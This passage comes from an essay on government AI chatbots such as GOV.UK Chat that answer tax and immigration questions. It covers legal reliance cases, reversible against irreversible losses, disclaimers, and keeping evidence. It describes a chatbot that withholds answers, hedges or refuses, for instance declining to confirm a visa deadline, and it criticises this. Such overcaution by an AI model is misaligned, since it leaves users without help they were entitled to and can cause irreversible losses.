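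Britain is more permissive about most legal advice, but giving immigration advice without being qualified is an offence. These restrictions protect people from incompetent or dishonest advisers. They are harder to justify when they lead a chatbot to withhold a correct answer from someone who can't afford a lawyer.

### Losses that later correction can't undo

A delayed refund is annoying but still arrives, whereas a missed deadline may end a right permanently. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Heckler*. It found that the health-care provider had lost no right and had only done something "which could be corrected at a later time", although it accepted that repaying the money might bankrupt the provider.

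In *Richmond*, Justice Stevens agreed with the result partly because the pensioner's loss was temporary and his extra earnings made up for some of it. He thought the court would protect a disabled serviceman who had permanently lost his whole pension by relying on a false promise. But in an older case described in the same judgment, a consular official wrongly told a pregnant woman that she couldn't return to the United States in her condition. As a result, her son was born abroad, and he later failed to establish his American citizenship. The court didn't think the official's mistake was serious enough to change that.

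How cautious an answer should be depends on whether the reader could recover from an error in it.

| Wrong answer | What could happen after someone corrects it | A safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will arrive in three weeks" | The refund arrives late | Give the usual time and say that it can vary |
| "You can't deduct the cost of home care" | The patient can claim, if she finds out before the deadline for correcting her return | Name the exception for chronic illness |
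| "You can deduct your MBA" | The student can repay the tax, but can't get the tuition fees back | Ask about the year and her job before she enrols |
| "You can apply a week after your visa expires" | A late application doesn't restore the protection she would have had | Start with the deadline, and tell her to apply before it |

In the home-care example, the patient could in principle reverse the loss but often never does, because they have no reason to doubt the answer. In the MBA example, a wrong answer about a reversible tax bill can lead to an irreversible decision. A student who wouldn't have enrolled without the deduction loses far more than the $440 penalty.

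When a loss would be irreversible, hedging more or refusing to answer can cause the loss it is meant to prevent. If a chatbot tells someone whose visa expires on 10 March only that it can't confirm the deadline, that person may spend a week looking for an adviser. "Apply before 10 March, even if you are still waiting for advice" is more useful.

Suppose waiting another week has a 5% chance of making her application late, being late would cost her $10,000, and applying now takes extra effort worth $20. Waiting has an expected cost of $500, so she should apply now even though the deadline probably hasn't passed. The same reasoning would not justify telling her to stop work or leave the country just in case, because those steps are hard to reverse.

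### Do disclaimers protect users?

The case for disclaimers is that they lead users to check the answers they get. According to the Government Digital Service, people who tested GOV.UK Chat expected accuracy warnings and appreciated being able to check answers at the source.

Research on whether disclaimers make people more careful is mixed. Checking can prevent losses, but the pensioner would have to follow the link and also realise that her rental profit counts. The warning may protect the government just by being on the screen.

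Which? concludes that GOV.UK Chat users still owe the correct tax when the chatbot is wrong, and may face a penalty if they pay the wrong amount or miss a deadline. It thinks they are unlikely to overturn a penalty by citing the chatbot's error, because the app repeatedly tells them to double-check. This is Which?'s reading rather than an official ruling, but it fits HMRC's test that advice must be "without qualification". In *Moffatt*, by contrast, the company paid even though the customer could have found the right rule through the chatbot's link.

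Official websites have long used broader disclaimers. Taxation's *Help yourself* (2021) quotes GOV.UK's terms at the time, which told readers to get professional or specialist advice "before doing anything on the basis of the content". Many people use GOV.UK because they can't afford such advice. The warning doesn't protect them if they can't follow it, but the government can cite it afterwards if the content was wrong.

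A warning that names the missing condition can help the reader as well as protect the agency. In a case described in Taxation's *Can we rely on Revenue manuals?*, a tribunal refused to hold HMRC to its manual partly because the manual warned that it might not apply to tax avoidance. The taxpayers' own emails suggested avoidance, so the warning was relevant to them. Telling the pensioner "If the total is more than £35,000, you do have to repay" would also weaken any claim against HMRC, but it would give her the correct rule before she made a mistake, so she would be much less likely to need a claim.

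Users can improve their position a little by keeping evidence. LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* recommends saving a dated copy of any page they rely on, even if they decide they don't need to do anything, because the copy could help them argue against a penalty. LITRG also advises taking screenshots of the chatbot's answers. The government's web archive may have a copy of an old web page, but it won't have a private conversation.

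According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversation history for 90 days. A landlord who asks about the 2026–27 tax year in July 2026 would lose access to the answer in October, more than a year before the online return is due in January 2028. The government could let users download a dated copy of each answer with its sources, and promise not to penalise anyone who gave accurate facts and reasonably followed the answer. It could do both without accepting liability for the tax.
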